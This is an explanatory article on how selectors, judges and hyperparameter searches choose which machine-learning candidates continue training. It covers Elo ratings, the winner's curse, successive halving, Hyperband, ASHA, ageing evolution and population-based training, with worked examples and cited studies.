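# How a judge or selector chooses which AI system is trained further

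## What a selector does in a training pipeline

Developers of machine-learning systems usually train several versions with different settings, save copies along the way, compare them, and continue from whichever did best. Each version being compared is a candidate, which may be a whole model, a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), a set of settings, or an agent (a model with the code and instructions that let it act). The selector is the rule, test or model that compares the candidates and determines which continue.

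A selector can be as simple as one line of code that keeps the model with the lowest error. It can also be a match between two programs, a benchmark, a panel of users or another AI model. An AI model that reads and rates the candidates' outputs is called a judge. Later training starts from what the selector keeps, so a trait that helped a candidate pass carries over into the next round, whether or not anyone wanted it. A good candidate that tests badly by chance is lost.

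### The selection loop

Pipelines with a selector differ enormously in scale but go through the same steps.

1. Produce candidates. Developers start several runs with different hyperparameters, which are settings of the training process, such as the learning rate, that training itself does not learn. Or they take checkpoints from a single run, or let a program alter an existing model's code or written instructions.
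2. Score them. Each candidate takes a test and receives a number, its selection score (evolutionary methods call it fitness). The test often uses a validation set: examples that developers keep out of training and use for choosing among candidates.
3. Choose which candidates continue.
4. Pass something on. The inheritance is whatever the next round takes from the winner: its weights, its hyperparameters, its architecture, its code, or only a piece of text.
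5. Train or alter again, and return to the first step.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies a small version of this, in which a language model improves its own instructions. In each round, the model sees the current instruction (the incumbent) and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. All of them go through the same set of test questions, and the best one replaces the incumbent only if it scores higher.

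A team that picks one checkpoint for release goes through the selection loop once, but an evolutionary search may go through it thousands of times, so errors that would hardly matter in a single choice can add up.

### Selection and gradient training

In ordinary training, by contrast, a loss function measures how wrong a model's outputs are, and calculus gives the slope of that loss with respect to every weight in the network. Each training step then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. This only works if the loss is differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in a weight produces a tiny, computable change in the loss.

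A selector scores trained candidates and keeps some of them, without computing gradients or changing weights. Because it only needs scores it can rank, it can use criteria that are useless as a training loss, such as whether a program compiles, who won a game, or which of two answers a user liked. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which weaker runs copy stronger ones. It notes that the evaluation function need not be differentiable or the same as the function used to update the weights, but that the two should be correlated. If training changes the candidates in ways unrelated to the selection score, the selector can choose only among accidental differences.

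Selection is also much less precise than a gradient step. A gradient step uses a separate slope for each of perhaps billions of weights, whereas the choice of one candidate out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information. The selector also can't improve on the best candidate in the pool. Selection is powerful because it is repeated. If slightly longer answers score slightly higher in every round, answers will tend to get longer over the rounds, even though no loss function includes a term for length. This tendency of repeated choice to make some traits more common among the survivors is called selection pressure.

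### Kinds of choice and kinds of criterion

The simplest selector ranks the candidates and keeps the top one. A more cautious selector drops only the worst candidates, such as the bottom half. Its test only has to separate poor candidates from decent ones, and several different candidates survive. A gate passes or fails one candidate by comparing it with the incumbent or a fixed threshold. Unlike a ranking, a gate can reject every candidate and leave the incumbent in place. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used a gate that required a new network to win a match against the current best before replacing it. In a tournament, the candidates play each other or compete for a judge's preference. This removes the need for an answer key but makes the result depend on which other candidates are in the pool.

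Any of these can use almost any criterion. Validation loss, the average error on the validation set, takes little compute to measure and is close to what training already optimises. Task success counts solved problems, and it becomes more precise as the number of problems grows. A model that gets about half of 100 questions right has a standard error of 5 points on its score, so a true difference of one point between two candidates is too small to detect. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is half a point. Win rate is the share of games or comparisons a candidate wins. A judge's ratings and users' votes can cover qualities that no answer key does, such as tone or helpfulness, but they also reflect the raters' tastes. Safety tests usually serve as gates, since developers tend to want candidates to meet a minimum standard and do not need the safest one to win.

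How a judge is asked to evaluate answers also affects how consistently it picks the same winner. In *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, Xu, Li and Salas (2026) used a language model to choose among late checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images. Checkpoints at that stage differ so little that noise in the scores can hide the differences. They had the judge score each answer alone, rank several answers side by side, or compare two at a time, and repeated the evaluation on random subsets of about 2,400 samples. Consistency in the choice of winner was 0.38 for scoring alone, 0.82 for side-by-side ranking and 0.89 for pairs. The figure for pairs is somewhat inflated because only the finalists reached that stage. High consistency also doesn't show that the choices are correct, since a judge that always preferred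 the longer answer would be very consistent.

### From wins to a ranking

Matches and paired comparisons leave behind a pile of wins and losses. The usual way to turn them into one number per candidate is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each candidate i has a rating Ri, and the ratings imply a probability for every pairing:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri)/400))

When two candidates have equal ratings, each has a predicted 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated candidate's chance to 64%, a lead of 200 raises it to 76%, and a lead of 400 raises it to about 91%, or odds of ten to one. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every candidate changes none of them. A rating therefore shows where a candidate stands in its pool and does not measure its absolute quality.

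The ratings change after each comparison. *UniCBE* (2025), a framework for comparing language models, gives the rule as new rating = old rating + K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the win probability the formula gave beforehand, and K sets the size of the change. Suppose a new model rated 1500 is compared with an incumbent rated 1600, and K is 32. P for the new model is 0.36, so its rating rises by 20.5 points if it wins and falls by 11.5 if it loses.

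Because each result adjusts the current ratings, recent comparisons count more than old ones, and the same results in a different order can produce a different ranking. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) gives this as the reason several research groups moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of probability curve but fits all the results at once with equal weight. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a third option alongside these two, the plain win rate against one fixed baseline model. This is easy to compute and explain, but two candidates that both beat the baseline may never have been compared with each other.

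Elo and Bradley-Terry both assume that strength is a single number, so no set of ratings can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry assumption on eight collections of real results, including chess, Go, tennis and votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two language models, and found that all eight departed from it by more than chance would explain. Elo still predicted results about as well as more flexible systems in most of them. On the language-model votes, its average prediction loss was 0.661, against 0.662 for a system that tracks every pair separately. Treating every comparison as a coin toss would give 0.693, so none of the systems predicted single votes well. Tang and colleagues also warn that Elo can fail to produce a consistent overall order when the matchmaking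 is uneven, even if the data contain no cycles. For a selector, this is a serious problem only among the top candidates. If two of them have similar ratings, a direct match between them is better evidence than the gap in their ratings.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Every criterion so far has some noise, which raises the expected score of the winner when the highest score is chosen. Suppose the true quality of ten candidates varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a test adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + 4), or about 2.24. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's selection score is on average about 1.54 × 2.24 ≈ 3.4 points above the mean.

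Most of the winner's measured lead is luck. The measured scores have a variance of 5, of which true quality accounts for 1 and noise for 4. If both are normally distributed, a candidate's expected real advantage is its measured advantage times 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The winner is therefore expected to be about 0.7 points better than average, and its score overstates that advantage by 2.7 points. This overstatement is called selection optimism, or the winner's curse.

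Hu and Tang give the general result. Write s for the spread of true quality, e for the spread of the noise, σ = √(s² + e²) for the spread of the scores, h² = s²/σ² for the real share, and m for the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. When the candidates' errors are independent:

real gain = h² × σ × m

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × m

The first line is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders have long used to predict how much of a parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. Putting other numbers into the two lines shows where effort is worthwhile. In every row, true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point.

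| Candidates | Noise (standard deviation) | Winner's score above average | Real part | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 100 raises the real gain from 0.7 to 1.1 points. Halving the noise with only 10 candidates gives the same improvement. If the noise comes from having too few test questions, halving it takes four times as many questions. Adding candidates also makes the reported score far more misleading, while a longer test makes it less so. Even the noisy choice among 10 candidates is better than a random pick, which would gain nothing.

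None of this requires a biased test. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) argues that managers who always take the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't assume normal distributions. The proof compares the winner with the candidate that is truly best. The winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's, and its true quality is no higher. So the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at least as much as the best candidate's score exceeds its own. If the test is unbiased, the best candidate's excess averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

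The size of the effect depends on whether the errors in the candidates' scores are independent. If the validation questions happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Errors that affect only one candidate's score mislead a selector because they can change the ranking.

A gate has the same problem even with only one candidate. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one standard deviation of the test noise. It still passes about 16% of the time, when the error in its favor is larger than the harm. Hu and Tang calculate that the average error among these accepted cases is 1.53 standard deviations. On average, an accepted change therefore appears to improve the system by about half a standard deviation when it actually makes it worse by a full one. Someone reading a log of accepted changes would see steady progress.

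Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards its prior expectation. When all candidates have equally noisy scores and the same prior expectation, shrinking corrects the reported gain but does not change the ranking. It can change the choice when some candidates took a shorter test than others, because their scores are less reliable. The other remedy is for developers to check the winner once on a confirmation set of fresh examples that were not used in training or selection. In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) prove that fresh data remove a risk of false acceptance that otherwise grows with the number of candidates.

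### Over-fitting the selection score

In the worked example, a larger search always helps a little, but real searches can do harm. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that tuning against a selection score can make the chosen model worse, in the same way that training for too long on a small data set does.

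Their first experiment used artificial data so that they could calculate each model's true error. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 examples each and trained a simple classifier on every one, adjusting its hyperparameters step by step to reduce the cross-validation error. (Cross-validation splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has served as the test.) On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error fell for only roughly the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise. After that point, the search was fitting the hyperparameters to quirks of the 64 examples in each data set.

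The second experiment used thirteen standard benchmarks and two versions of the classifier. The first version had a single setting for how sensitive it was to differences between inputs, while the second had a separate setting for each input feature. Making all the second version's settings equal turns it into the first, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. It had the better average selection score but the worse test error on eight of the thirteen benchmarks. The clearest example was the heart-disease data, where the second version's selection score was clearly better but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the first.

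This goes beyond the selection optimism in the worked example, where the winner's score is inflated but the winner is still a better bet than a random pick. The difference is probably that the example assumes all candidates come from one distribution with equal noise. A search with many adjustable settings can reach candidates that are actually poor but unusually free to fit the noise in a small sample, and a selector that uses only the score will favour them.

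Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. A test that scores every candidate 5 points too high still selects the best one, but a test that is correct on average often selects the wrong one if its scores vary widely from sample to sample. When they enlarged the validation set from 64 examples to 256, the chosen hyperparameters clustered much more tightly around the true optimum.

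They also examined a shortcut that researchers sometimes use in published work, which is to tune hyperparameters on all their data before running cross-validation. This lets the test examples influence the choice. Compared with repeating the tuning inside every split, the shortcut made the error look lower on all thirteen benchmarks, by as much as 1.2 percentage points. Gaps of that size were often as large as the differences between competing learning algorithms, so a comparison that used the shortcut could pick the wrong one. These data sets were small, with between 140 and 1,300 training examples, and a language-model developer may have far more test questions. But the candidates in a late-stage comparison are also much closer in performance, and how much of a win is luck depends on the ratio of noise to real difference.

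### Four questions about any selector

- What does it score? The criterion always stands in for something else that the developers care about. Where the two come apart there is room for an evaluation shortcut, a behaviour that raises the selection score without the ability the score is meant to measure.
- How noisy is the score, compared with the real differences between candidates? The answer depends on the number of test items, on how many candidates compete, and on whether round after round reuses the same items.
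- Over what horizon does it judge? A run that trails after an hour may lead after a week, and an early test favours fast starters. A change can also be harmless today and make later improvements harder.
- What does the next round inherit? If only hyperparameters pass on, the next model starts afresh and a lucky winner does limited damage. If the weights pass on, so does everything the winner learned, including habits that no test looked at.

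## AutoML searches: successive halving and ageing evolution

Automated machine learning (AutoML) uses software to make choices that engineers would otherwise make by trial and error. The main ones are the training hyperparameters and the network's architecture, meaning which operations it contains and how they connect. The simplest method, random search, draws configurations at random, trains each one in full and keeps the one with the best validation score. It is easy to implement correctly, but it uses much of its compute on configurations that looked unpromising early in training.

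Successive halving saves that compute by stopping weak runs early. Ageing evolution trains every candidate for the same time but makes new candidates from the better old ones. A run that survives a round of successive halving keeps its weights and continues training, whereas a new candidate in ageing evolution inherits only an architecture and trains from scratch.

### Successive halving

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took successive halving from research on multi-armed bandits, where a gambler with a limited number of pulls must find the best of several slot machines. In their version, each configuration is a machine, and each pull trains it a little more. The original rule drops the worst half after every round, but many later versions keep only a third or a quarter.

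Suppose a search starts with 27 configurations, keeps a third of them after each round and trains each for at most 27 units. A unit can be an hour, a fixed number of training steps or an epoch (one pass through the training data).

1. Train all 27 configurations for 1 unit each. This costs 27 units.
2. Rank them by validation loss and continue the best 9 until each has had 3 units. They need 2 more units each, which costs 18.
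3. Continue the best 3 of those to 9 units, for another 18.
4. Continue the best one to 27 units, for another 18.

The total is 81 units, compared with 729 for training all 27 in full. This assumes the software saves a checkpoint of every run and resumes the survivors. If the survivors restart from scratch in each round, the total is 108 units.

With 81 units, random search could train only three configurations to the end. If the early rankings were perfect and quality followed a normal distribution, successive halving would find a configuration about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of three random ones would average 0.85. Early rankings are imperfect, so the real advantage is smaller.

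### Hyperband: varying the starting number

Successive halving requires someone to choose how many configurations to start with. For a fixed budget, starting with more means training each one less before the first cut. Starting with many is better if bad configurations can be identified after little training; otherwise, it is better to start with few. Usually nobody knows in advance which case applies.

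*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids choosing a single starting number of configurations by trying several in turn. Each number gets its own run of successive halving, called a bracket, with newly drawn configurations. With a maximum of 27 units and a rule that keeps one third of the configurations at each step, the paper's formula gives four brackets.

| Configurations at the start | Schedule | Cost if runs resume |
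|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 train to 1 unit, 9 to 3, 3 to 9, 1 to 27 | 81 |
| 12 | 12 train to 3 units, 4 to 9, 1 to 27 | 78 |
| 6 | 6 train to 9 units, 2 to 27 | 90 |
| 4 | 4 train to 27 units | 108 |

The last bracket is always plain random search, so Hyperband can be slower than random search by at most a constant factor, as *DEHB* (2021) notes. The same paper identifies a weakness in how Hyperband draws new configurations, which is that it samples them at random without using the results of those already tried.

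The extra brackets help more on some problems than on others. When Li and colleagues tuned a small network that reads handwritten digits, the second most aggressive of five brackets did best on average over 70 trials, and Hyperband, which runs all five, came close. On three harder image data sets, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search. But repeating the most aggressive bracket did much better than Hyperband on two of them, so the more cautious brackets mostly wasted compute there.

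### ASHA: promoting without waiting

Ordinary successive halving ranks the runs in a round only after all of them have finished. When many machines work in parallel, the fast ones sit idle until the slowest is done. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this problem with a schedule for two machines. The asynchronous successive halving algorithm (ASHA), from Liam Li, Jamieson and colleagues in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (2018), removes the wait. The first author of Hyperband is a different Li, Lisha Li.

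ASHA calls each level of training a rung. Whenever a machine becomes free, ASHA looks for a configuration that is in the best third of those that have finished its rung so far and has not yet moved up. If it finds one, the machine trains that configuration to the next rung. Otherwise, the machine starts a new random configuration at the bottom rung. The first promotion can therefore happen as soon as three configurations have finished 1 unit.

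Some of these early promotions are mistakes, because the best of the first three may turn out to be mediocre among 27. Li and colleagues estimate the number of mistakes in the bottom rung at roughly the square root of the number of configurations, or about 10 in 100 but only 100 in 10,000. A mistaken promotion wastes compute but doesn't eliminate a better configuration, because those that miss the cut are only paused. ASHA can promote them later, once weaker configurations arrive and enlarge the best third.

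The benefit is greatest when training times vary. In one test on image classifiers, a full run took 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 27 minutes. ASHA reached the target error in under 25 minutes on 25 machines, compared with about 700 minutes on a single machine. In another test, ASHA tuned a language model on 500 machines and found a good configuration in about the time needed to train one model.

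The default settings that Li and colleagues propose keep only a quarter of the configurations at each rung, and the first cut can come after 1/256 (0.4%) of full training. All of these methods depend on the ranking of configurations staying fairly consistent from rung to rung. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, says that it often does, which is partly why premature promotions do little harm in practice.

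### When learning curves cross

Suppose a fast starter has an error of 20 + 20/t percent after t units of training, and a slow starter has 12 + 60/t percent.

| Units of training | Fast starter's error | Slow starter's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 32.0% |
| 9 | 22.2% | 18.7% |
| 27 | 20.7% | 14.2% |

The curves cross at 5 units. In the search with 27 configurations, the slow starter must rank in the top nine after 1 unit and the top three after 3 units, and it trails badly at both points. If most of the others resemble the fast starter, the search drops it in the first round and ends with a model whose error is about 6.5 points higher than it could have reached. No one could tell this from the search's records, because the slow starter's log ends at 72%.

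Jamieson and Talwalkar worked out when an early comparison is certain to be right. The current order of two runs must be their final order if each run's loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final values. Here the curves level off at 20% and 12%, so half the gap is 4 points. A comparison at 9 units gives the right answer, but the condition doesn't guarantee it, because the slow starter comes within 4 points of its final value only after 15 units. The guarantee comes later still when the final losses are closer together.

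In a real search, nobody knows how far a run is from its final value. Jamieson and Talwalkar conclude that a search can never entirely rule out a candidate, however bad it looks. Hyperband partly protects slow starters, because its bracket of six first compares configurations at 9 units, where the slow starter is already ahead. But that bracket draws only six new configurations, which may not include such a slow starter.

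### How well early scores predict final ones

The most direct test of successive halving comes from Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves for standard classifiers on tabular data. They ran the method on five classifiers whose curves rarely cross and on another five whose curves often do. It almost always picked the best or second-best classifier in the first group, but did so less often in the second. The resource was the number of training examples, not training time. About 14% of the curves were irregular in some way, for instance by getting worse with more data, but curves can cross without being irregular, as the two smooth curves in the worked example do.

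*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for language models. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The study trained models of five sizes with many combinations of two hyperparameters, and compared their ranking at about 30% of training with the final ranking, using an average over eleven benchmarks. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

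| Model size (parameters) | Rank correlation, 30% of training against the end |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 0.63 |

These predictions are useful, though weaker for the larger models, where a wasted run uses the most compute. For the 4-billion model, the configuration leading at 30% also finished first. The best settings for the 1.7-billion model gave the worst result on the 4-billion model among the nine configurations tried on both, so a short run of the 4-billion model was far more informative than a complete run of the smaller one. However, each configuration was trained only once, so it's unclear how much of the change in rankings was due to chance.

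Early scores can correlate closely with final scores overall and still rank the best candidates unreliably. *Super Apriel* (2026) compared many ways of arranging the layers of a language model and found a rank correlation above 0.98 between early and final scores. Yet for its 15-billion-parameter model, the order among the best arrangements fluctuated strongly. Nearly all of an early top 50 stayed in the top 50, but for the top 10 the paper reports only that more than half did. That is reliable enough for the early rounds of successive halving, but not for the last rounds, when the selector has to choose among good candidates.

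Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026), in *Faynt*, ran into this while training a small network to play the video game *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. They started with eight training recipes and cut them to four, then two, then one. At the last cut, the two recipes' losses differed by 0.000026, about as much as the score varied when the team evaluated the same weights twice. The winner then got worse as training continued. The team retrained both finalists from scratch, and the two stayed almost level until the original winner's training collapsed, an instability the early scores had not shown. They chose the runner-up, which had reached a slightly lower loss and remained stable for longer.

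A simple precaution is to end the eliminations sooner. In the example with 27 configurations, training each of the last three for the full 27 units raises the total from 81 units to 117, still less than a sixth of what it would take to train all 27 fully. Averaging a candidate's score over several neighbouring checkpoints also helps. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on one science benchmark varied by up to 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training, and that averaging made comparisons between models more reliable.

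Averaging does not help when the early score measures the wrong thing. Most language-model training lowers the learning rate towards the end, which can reduce the loss more for some candidates than for others. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. They found that the loss curves could cross several times during this final phase, and they recommend comparing only finished runs. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that a checkpoint taken partway through a long run is consistently worse than a model whose whole schedule was planned to end at that point. A search could let every short run complete its own schedule, but the survivors would then have to start again, as in the 108-unit version of the example. Scores also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the candidates when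 the training data keep changing, as *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes.

Which score a selector uses can matter more than when it is measured. Mahadik and colleagues found that picking the configuration with the lowest final validation loss gave a result about halfway between the best and the worst on their benchmarks. For the smallest model, it picked the configuration that did worst on the chat benchmarks. Even an early validation loss that perfectly predicted the final one would therefore not have helped.

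They also compared search methods in simulation, using four statistical models fitted to their recorded runs. With a budget of about sixteen full runs, ASHA clearly beat random search under two of the four models. Only one method did so under all four models. It trains every configuration to the end and uses the results to decide what to try next. With a budget of about two full runs, no method had a detectable advantage. The searches tuned only two hyperparameters, and early stopping probably helps more in a large search space where most configurations are bad.

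### Ageing evolution

Training is also partly random. An architecture trained twice from different random starting weights reaches different accuracies, and a mediocre one will occasionally do very well. A search that keeps its best results and builds on them can therefore spend a long time refining architectures that scored well by luck.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues at Google Brain proposed a remedy in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018). They searched for networks that classify images. Each architecture consists of two small building blocks, repeated in a fixed pattern. A block combines five pairs of operations, such as convolutions and pooling, and the search decides which operations to use and how to connect them.

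1. Train 100 random architectures and record their validation accuracy. These are the population.
2. Draw 25 members at random. The most accurate of them becomes the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture and, in most cases, make one random change, either replacing an operation or reconnecting one of its inputs.
4. Train this child from scratch, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
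5. Remove the oldest member, however good it is, and return to step 2.

Choosing a parent from a random group in this way is called tournament selection. The larger the group, the more strongly the search favours the leaders. With a group of one, every member of the population has the same chance of becoming a parent. A common version of the method removes the worst member of the group in step 5, whereas ageing evolution removes the oldest member of the population.

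The difference is large for the best model. Any given member has about a 22% chance of appearing in a group of 25. Under ageing evolution, it stays for 100 rounds, so even the best model has only about 22 children before the search removes it. If the search instead removes the worst model each round, the best one is never removed. In a search of 20,000 models, a model that scored very well early by luck could then have more than 4,000 children.

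Suppose an architecture averages 90% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs, and one run happens to reach 92.5%. An identical copy has about a 0.6% chance of doing as well. The lucky model wins most of its tournaments because of its inflated score, an example of selection optimism, but after 100 rounds it is removed from the population. Its children are trained from scratch, so they score around 90% unless a change improves them. An architecture therefore lasts only if its descendants also train well. Since only about 5% of children are exact copies, ageing evolution probably also favours architectures that still work after a small change.

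Real and colleagues compared ageing with removing the worst model in five small-scale settings with different data sets and search spaces. Ageing gave significantly better results in all but one, where the experiments were extremely short. In the two larger search spaces, every run with ageing beat every run without it. To check whether noise was the reason, they built an artificial problem whose only difficulty was a noisy score. The two methods did equally well on easy versions, but ageing did better as the problem grew. Real and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, which seems fair because the artificial problem contains no neural networks.

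Ageing does not stop a model from being chosen at the end because of a lucky training run, since the algorithm returns the most accurate model in its entire history, including those it removed. Real and colleagues therefore took the top 20 models from each search, enlarged them and retrained them for 600 epochs instead of 25. This is a good check on luck, but the search still depends on small, briefly trained networks to predict which architectures will be good when they are larger and fully trained.

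### Comparison with random search and reinforcement learning

The main experiment compared ageing evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, which was then the leading approach. In the reinforcement-learning version, a second network proposes architectures and receives their accuracy as a reward. Each method had five runs of 20,000 models, and each run took 450 graphics processors about a week. All three used the same code to build, train and evaluate the candidates.

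Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search and ended with similar accuracy. Evolution reached half of the final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took, so it would have been clearly ahead if the searches had stopped early. After enlargement, the evolved networks were more accurate than those from random search with a similar amount of computation. They were about as accurate as those from reinforcement learning but needed less computation to run.

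The best evolved network, AmoebaNet-A, had a test error of 3.34% on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, compared with 3.41% for a network of similar size from the earlier reinforcement-learning study. The margin of error was 0.06 points, so the improvement in accuracy was slight at best. The stronger result is that this simple selector matched a more complicated method.

The networks' lower compute use is harder to explain, because the search selected for accuracy alone. Real and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the search may have favoured fast networks by accident. Many machines worked in parallel, and each child joined the population as soon as its training finished. A network that trained quickly could therefore produce children sooner, even if a slower one would have been more accurate.

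## Population-based training: weaker runs copy stronger ones

Population-based training (PBT) trains a fixed number of models, called the population, in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of a model that has fallen behind with those of a better one, changes the hyperparameters slightly and continues training. By contrast, successive halving stops weak runs, and ageing evolution trains every new candidate from scratch. A PBT search takes about as long as a single training run but uses as many machines as there are models.

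The copy includes everything the better model has learned. A bad choice is therefore harder to undo than in ageing evolution.

### The five functions

Jaderberg and colleagues describe PBT as five functions that each member of the population calls for itself.

1. Step: update the weights by gradient descent, using the member's current hyperparameters.
2. Eval: measure the member's selection score. For game-playing agents, this was the average reward over the last ten episodes. For a translation model, it was BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.
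3. Ready: check whether the member has trained long enough since its last change. The translation models reached this point every 2,000 steps in a run of 400,000.
4. Exploit: compare the member with the rest of the population and, if it is doing badly, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better member.
5. Explore: if the member has just copied another, alter the copied hyperparameters, either by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2 or by drawing new values from the original range.

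The usual rule for the fourth function is truncation selection. It ranks the population, and each member in the bottom 20% copies a randomly chosen member of the top 20%. In a population of 40, the worst eight copy from the best eight, and the other 24 carry on as they were.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a binary tournament, in which each member picks another at random and copies it if it has a higher score. Truncation selection did slightly better when they trained image generators. A third rule reduces the effect of noise: a member copies a randomly chosen rival only if the rival's last ten rewards are significantly higher in a statistical test.

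### Why copying helps: two workers and a hidden objective

The 2017 paper illustrates the method with a problem small enough to follow by hand. The aim is to maximise

Q(θ) = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

which has its highest value, 1.2, when both numbers are zero. Training cannot use Q directly. It can only follow the slope of a substitute,

Q̂(θ | h) = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. The selector, however, can read off the value of Q. There are two workers, both starting from θ = (0.9, 0.9), one with h = (1, 0) and the other with h = (0, 1).

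The first worker drives θ₀ to zero but never changes θ₁, because its substitute objective ignores θ₁. On its own, it can't score above 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The second worker's objective ignores θ₀ instead, so it ends at the same score.

Now suppose the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four steps. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that four steps halve whichever number a worker is reducing, each worker keeps its own h, and in a tie the second worker copies the first.

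| Training steps | Best Q, separate runs | Best Q, with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 1.10 |

After four steps, the second worker copies the first one's weights, which keeps the progress on θ₀, and starts reducing θ₁ from there. By step 8 the second worker is well ahead, and the first copies it in turn. The resulting weights have trained under both settings alternately, which neither worker could have done alone. In the original version, the weaker worker also perturbs its hyperparameters, and the pair reaches the optimum. Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying produced most of the improvement and perturbation added a little more.

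The example favors PBT, since neither starting setting could succeed by itself. But it shows that PBT finds a schedule of settings that change during training, rather than a single good configuration.

### Separating the weights from the hyperparameters

The main experiments compared PBT with random search using the same number of workers. On fifteen tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, PBT raised the best agent's average score from 93% of human performance to 106%. On four Atari games the average rose from 147% to 181%, but on six small StarCraft II tasks it rose only from 36% to 39%. For translation, the baseline was a carefully hand-tuned model, which PBT beat by 0.52 BLEU points on the validation set used for selection and by 0.35 on a separate test set. The smaller gain on the test set is consistent with selection optimism.

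To find out where the gains came from, Jaderberg and colleagues switched off parts of the method in runs with 20 workers on four DeepMind Lab tasks. One version copied and altered hyperparameters but did not copy weights, and another copied weights but kept each worker's hyperparameters fixed.

| Task | Random search | Hyperparameters only | Weights only | Full PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
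| Memory: water maze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe colour | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Maze with random goal | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Full PBT, which copies both weights and hyperparameters, beat random search on all four tasks and had the best score on three. Copying only hyperparameters was worse than random search on three tasks, perhaps because hyperparameters that suit one network at one point in training may not suit another. Copying only weights helped on two tasks and hurt on two. These results are consistent with the two kinds of copying working best together, but four tasks are limited evidence.

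An agent chosen for copying may have been lucky in training or only in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its own actions, two agents with identical settings can end up performing very differently because one happened to find a good strategy. That agent is better, and so are its copies. But if an agent merely scored well by chance in ten episodes, its copies inherit nothing useful. The selector receives only one score, which doesn't distinguish between these cases.

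Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, tested weight copying alone on simulated robots, giving 32 agents the same fixed hyperparameters. The copying population beat 32 independent runs on two tasks in which robots learn to run or walk. They conclude that a substantial share of the gains from population methods comes from exploiting luck in training, not from tuning. But on other tasks, the copying population did worse than the independent runs.

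### Lowering the learning rate too early

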